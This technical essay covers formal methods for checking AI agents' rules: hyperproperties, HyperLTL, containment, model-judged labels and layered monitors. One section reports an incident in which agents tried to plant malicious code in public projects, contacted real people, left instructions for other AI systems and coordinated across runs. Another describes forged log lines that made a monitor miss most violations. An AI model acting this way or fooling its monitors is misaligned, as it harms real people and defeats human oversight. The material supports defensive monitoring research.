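A rule requiring equal treatment cannot be reduced to named states, even with better labels, because it compares one run with another. Suppose two suppliers, Alba and Brandt, send invoices with the same terms, and an agent handles each invoice in a separate run. An agent that pays both treats them equally, and so does one that refuses both. A formula that checks one run at a time would therefore have to accept all four runs: Alba paid, Brandt paid, Alba refused and Brandt refused. It would then also accept an agent that pays Alba and refuses Brandt.

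In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) named such rules and defined them precisely. An ordinary property is a set of traces, and a system satisfies it if all the system's traces are in the set. A hyperproperty is a set of sets of traces, and a system satisfies it if the set of all the system's traces is one of those sets.

If deleting some of a system's runs can make it break a rule, the rule is a hyperproperty. When every run obeys "no transfer before approval", the runs left after a deletion still obey it. This is not true of Clarkson and Schneider's example, a limit of 1 second on the mean response time over all runs. Suppose 99 runs have one response each that takes half a second, and another run has one that takes 20 seconds. The mean is about 0.7 seconds, so the system complies. Deleting 95 of the fast runs raises the mean to 4.4 seconds, which breaks the limit. A limit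 on the mean within each run would be an ordinary property, but it would reject the slow run, which the limit over all runs allows.

Non-interference is the best-known hyperproperty in computer security. It requires that the actions of users with access to secrets have no effect on what other users can observe. A version for the payment agent might be that confidential salary data in its files must not affect what it writes to suppliers. To judge one run, a tester needs to know what the agent would have written without the salary data.

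Retraining can break a hyperproperty without producing any new behaviour. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that freely chooses to output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, so its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. A version that always outputs the secret bit does nothing the original couldn't do, but it reveals the secret every time. If training makes an agent more predictable in this way, earlier results for rules about single runs still hold, but earlier results for rules that compare runs may not.

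Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2014), in *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*, extended linear temporal logic so that a formula can refer to several runs. Their logic, HyperLTL, puts quantifiers over traces at the start of the formula and marks each proposition with the trace it belongs to. Equal treatment then becomes:

∀π ∀π′ ( *same_terms*(π, π′) → ( F *transfer*(π) ↔ F *transfer*(π′) ) )

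For every two runs π and π′ that start with the same amount, due date and approval status, the agent eventually pays in one if and only if it eventually pays in the other. *Same_terms* abbreviates a list of equalities between propositions at step 0. The formula uses F ("eventually") on each side because HyperLTL compares traces step by step. The stricter condition G (*transfer*(π) ↔ *transfer*(π′)) would count a payment that came one step later in one run than in the other as unequal treatment.

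HyperLTL can also permit particular disclosures. For example, a password checker has to reveal whether a password was correct, and Clarkson and colleagues give a formula that allows this but forbids any other disclosure. By contrast, the first-order language of Elkoussy and Perez cannot express hyperproperties. They mention non-interference between parallel tool calls as a hyperproperty that may matter when several agents work together.

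### What it costs to compare runs

The time needed to prove a HyperLTL formula for a finite model of a system depends on the formula's quantifiers. If they are all of the same kind, as in the equal-treatment formula, an algorithm can check the formula in time polynomial in the number of states. Mixing "for all" and "there exists" makes the problem harder. The computing time of Clarkson and colleagues' prototype grows exponentially with the size of the program and doubly exponentially with the length of the formula, and they call the prototype impractical for real programs.

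These computational demands don't apply to a tester who has only logs. Checking the equal-treatment formula on n runs requires comparing n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 44,551 pairs for 299 runs and nearly 50 million for 10,000. Most of these pairs are useless because the invoices differ. It is better to run each invoice twice, changing only the supplier's name. One pair treated unequally is enough to refute the formula.

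Logs aren't enough to determine whether an agent satisfies a rule that combines "for all" with "there exists". For example, one version of non-interference requires every run to have a partner, which is another run that has no secret input and looks the same to an outsider. If a recorded run has no partner in the log, the agent might still produce one later. Even if every recorded run has a partner, some unrecorded run might lack one.

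Randomness causes a further difficulty with language models. Suppose an agent refuses 5% of invoices at random, whoever sent them. It will treat the two suppliers differently in about 9.5% of matched pairs, so it breaks the formula without being biased towards either supplier. In 1,000 pairs, about 48 should favour Alba and about 48 Brandt. If 80 favour Alba and 15 favour Brandt, the agent is biased. To detect this, the tester has to compare the two rates, using the formula only to classify each pair.

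### Containment in a changing network

Other rules cannot be expressed in a particular formula language, even though the log contains everything needed to judge them. In the evacuation scenario of Kekatos and colleagues, a casualty's medical record may be stored only on approved computers and must not be able to reach any others. The agent can open channels between computers during a run. Opening a single channel can make an unapproved computer reachable, which breaks the rule even if the record has not moved.

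A first-order formula can state that a channel connects a to b, or that a path leads from a to b through one other computer:

∃c ( *channel*(a, c) ∧ *channel*(c, b) )

Longer paths need longer formulas, and no fixed formula covers paths of every length. Kekatos and colleagues use this known result to argue that no formula of metric first-order temporal logic expresses the containment rule correctly for networks of every size. The temporal operators don't help, because they range over moments in time and the path lies within a single moment. Even in a log with only one time point, the formula would have to find paths of any length.

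Kekatos and colleagues limit the claim in two ways. If the number of computers has a known upper bound, a long formula can list the possible paths and check the current channels at each step. The argument also doesn't apply to temporal logics with recursion, which can express reachability directly.

This limitation is also much easier to get around than the one about misleading replies. The compliant and violating runs have different logs, because the logs list the open channels. A labelling function can search the network at each step, as the spatial monitor of Kekatos and colleagues does, and set a proposition *exposed* whenever the record can reach an unapproved computer. The formula is then G ¬*exposed*. Reachability can therefore be reduced to a named state if a program outside the formula computes it.

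### An incident with several kinds of violation

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed a case in August that combines several of these difficulties. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which agents tried to solve a cybersecurity exercise on a simulated network. Across 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. It has found no evidence of resulting harm.

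AISI highlights four kinds of behaviour. A rule over logged events could flag part of each:

| Behaviour | What a rule over events could flag | What needs judgement or other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Trying to get malicious code into a public software project | New accounts and submissions on outside sites | Whether the code was malicious and the identities false |
| Contacting real people | Messages or files to outside recipients | Whether the content was deceptive or harmful |
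| Leaving instructions for other AI systems | Posts on outside sites | Whether the text would manipulate a system that read it |
| Cooperating with agents in other runs | Posts, and the use of accounts from outside the run | Whether one run influenced another |

The first alert came from an event, when AISI's general security monitoring detected data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network. Staff then found the other actions by scanning the transcripts automatically and having experts read them.

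The agents broke an open-ended rule. They had internet access for downloading tools, and nobody had specifically told them not to use it in other ways or not to deceive people. A formula that allowed downloads and forbade posts, messages and new accounts would have been easy to write, but AISI did not anticipate that agents would direct actions at real people.

The agents' intent is still unclear. AISI cannot yet say when they understood they were acting in the real world, or how far they believed the scenario was fictional. A rule about outside messages can be checked without answering these questions, although the answers affect how worrying the incident is.

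Agents in later runs found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind, so the runs were not independent. The calculations that estimate a violation rate from the number of clean or failed runs assume independence, so they do not apply to the 10 runs out of 122.

### Adding propositions

The simplest way to fix identical traces is to add a proposition. If *account_mentioned* is true whenever the agent's reply refers to the supplier's bank account, the frank and misleading runs get different traces, and a formula can distinguish them. But the agent might reply, "Yes, and the account details are on the invoice," which makes *account_mentioned* true and is just as misleading. Each added proposition separates the runs that somebody thought of but leaves others with identical traces.

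Added data can also be forged. The payee rule in the banking runs relies on the log's record of which accounts have appeared in earlier payments. Kekatos and colleagues inserted a line naming the attacker's account into runs that the rule had flagged. When the line looked like a structured record or a quotation of one, the rule stopped flagging 94.0% of the 403 banking runs. In a similar test on e-mail recipients, 99.0% of 203 runs were no longer flagged.

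They then changed the proposition so that an account counted as known only if it came from the response to a lookup the agent had made. After this change, none of the inserted lines worked, and detection and false alarms stayed the same. An attacker who could forge a lookup or take over the tool that answers it would still succeed. The two versions gave identical results on the original runs, so ordinary tests would not have shown which one was safe.

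### Letting a model judge the difficult propositions

A language model could instead read each reply and label the proposition *misleading* true or false, which captures distinctions that keywords miss. But if the rule is simply G ¬*misleading*, the formula adds almost nothing, because the model's labels already determine which replies break the rule.

The division of labour that Alamdari and colleagues propose, in which a model labels events and a program reasons about their order, is more useful when order matters. For example, after a misleading reply the agent might have to correct itself before it makes any transfer:

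G ( *misleading* → ((¬*transfer*) W *corrected*) )

The model then judges individual replies, and the monitor keeps track of an uncorrected one for as long as necessary.

The original difficulty returns as labelling errors that are hard to measure. If a labelling function misses a transfer, a tester can find the mistake in the bank's records. If it misses a misleading reply, the tester has to rely on human readers, who may disagree, so the error rate is uncertain.

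### Combining formal and judged checks

A system can also distinguish judged results from formal ones. Kekatos and colleagues use separate checks for the order of events, for locations and for the meaning of text. Each check returns one of four verdicts: satisfied, presumably satisfied, presumably violated or violated. "Presumably" means that a heuristic made the judgement. The combined verdict is the worst individual verdict, and the system records which checks produced it.

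The operator can have the system block presumed violations as well as definite ones, or block only the definite ones and pass the presumed ones to a person. Reporting the two separately shows when a verdict is uncertain, which a single true-or-false label would not.

In their simulations, the strict setting stopped every attack and refused no legitimate action, while each check alone, and each pair of checks, let a substantial share of attacks through. This is little evidence about understanding text, because the check for meaning was a fixed list of words and phrases with no measured error rate, and the researchers wrote both the list and the scenarios. The check would miss a cargo description that named ammunition in words outside the list. The combination also could not protect tools that bypassed a check, and a forged authorisation satisfied the rule that required one.

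### Formalising only an outer boundary

An engineer who cannot define a violation exactly can forbid a larger, simpler class of actions that contains it. For example, a rule can forbid all messages to outsiders, not just deceptive ones. An allow-list handles open-ended scope the same way, by forbidding every action that is not on it, including actions nobody has thought of. The formula can then be exact, and the monitor does not have to assess meaning or intent.

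Broad rules cause false alarms or make the agent less useful. A rule against sending any data to outside sites, for example, would also stop an agent from submitting a search query. Exceptions for harmless messages reduce these problems, but someone then has to define "harmless", which again requires judging what a message means.

A rule about procedure can sometimes replace a rule about content. *SoK* points out that four of the five commitments in the fact-checking profession's code of principles govern how checkers work rather than what they conclude. One of the four is to name sources in enough detail for readers to repeat the check.

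For the payment agent, the company could require a fixed form with every approval request. A program would use the bank's records to fill in the number of earlier payments to the same account. A monitor could check that the form precedes each approval, and the manager would no longer depend on the agent's reply to learn that the account is new. But the form wouldn't cover every question a manager might ask. If the company added a field for the agent to explain unusual cases, the agent could write something misleading there.
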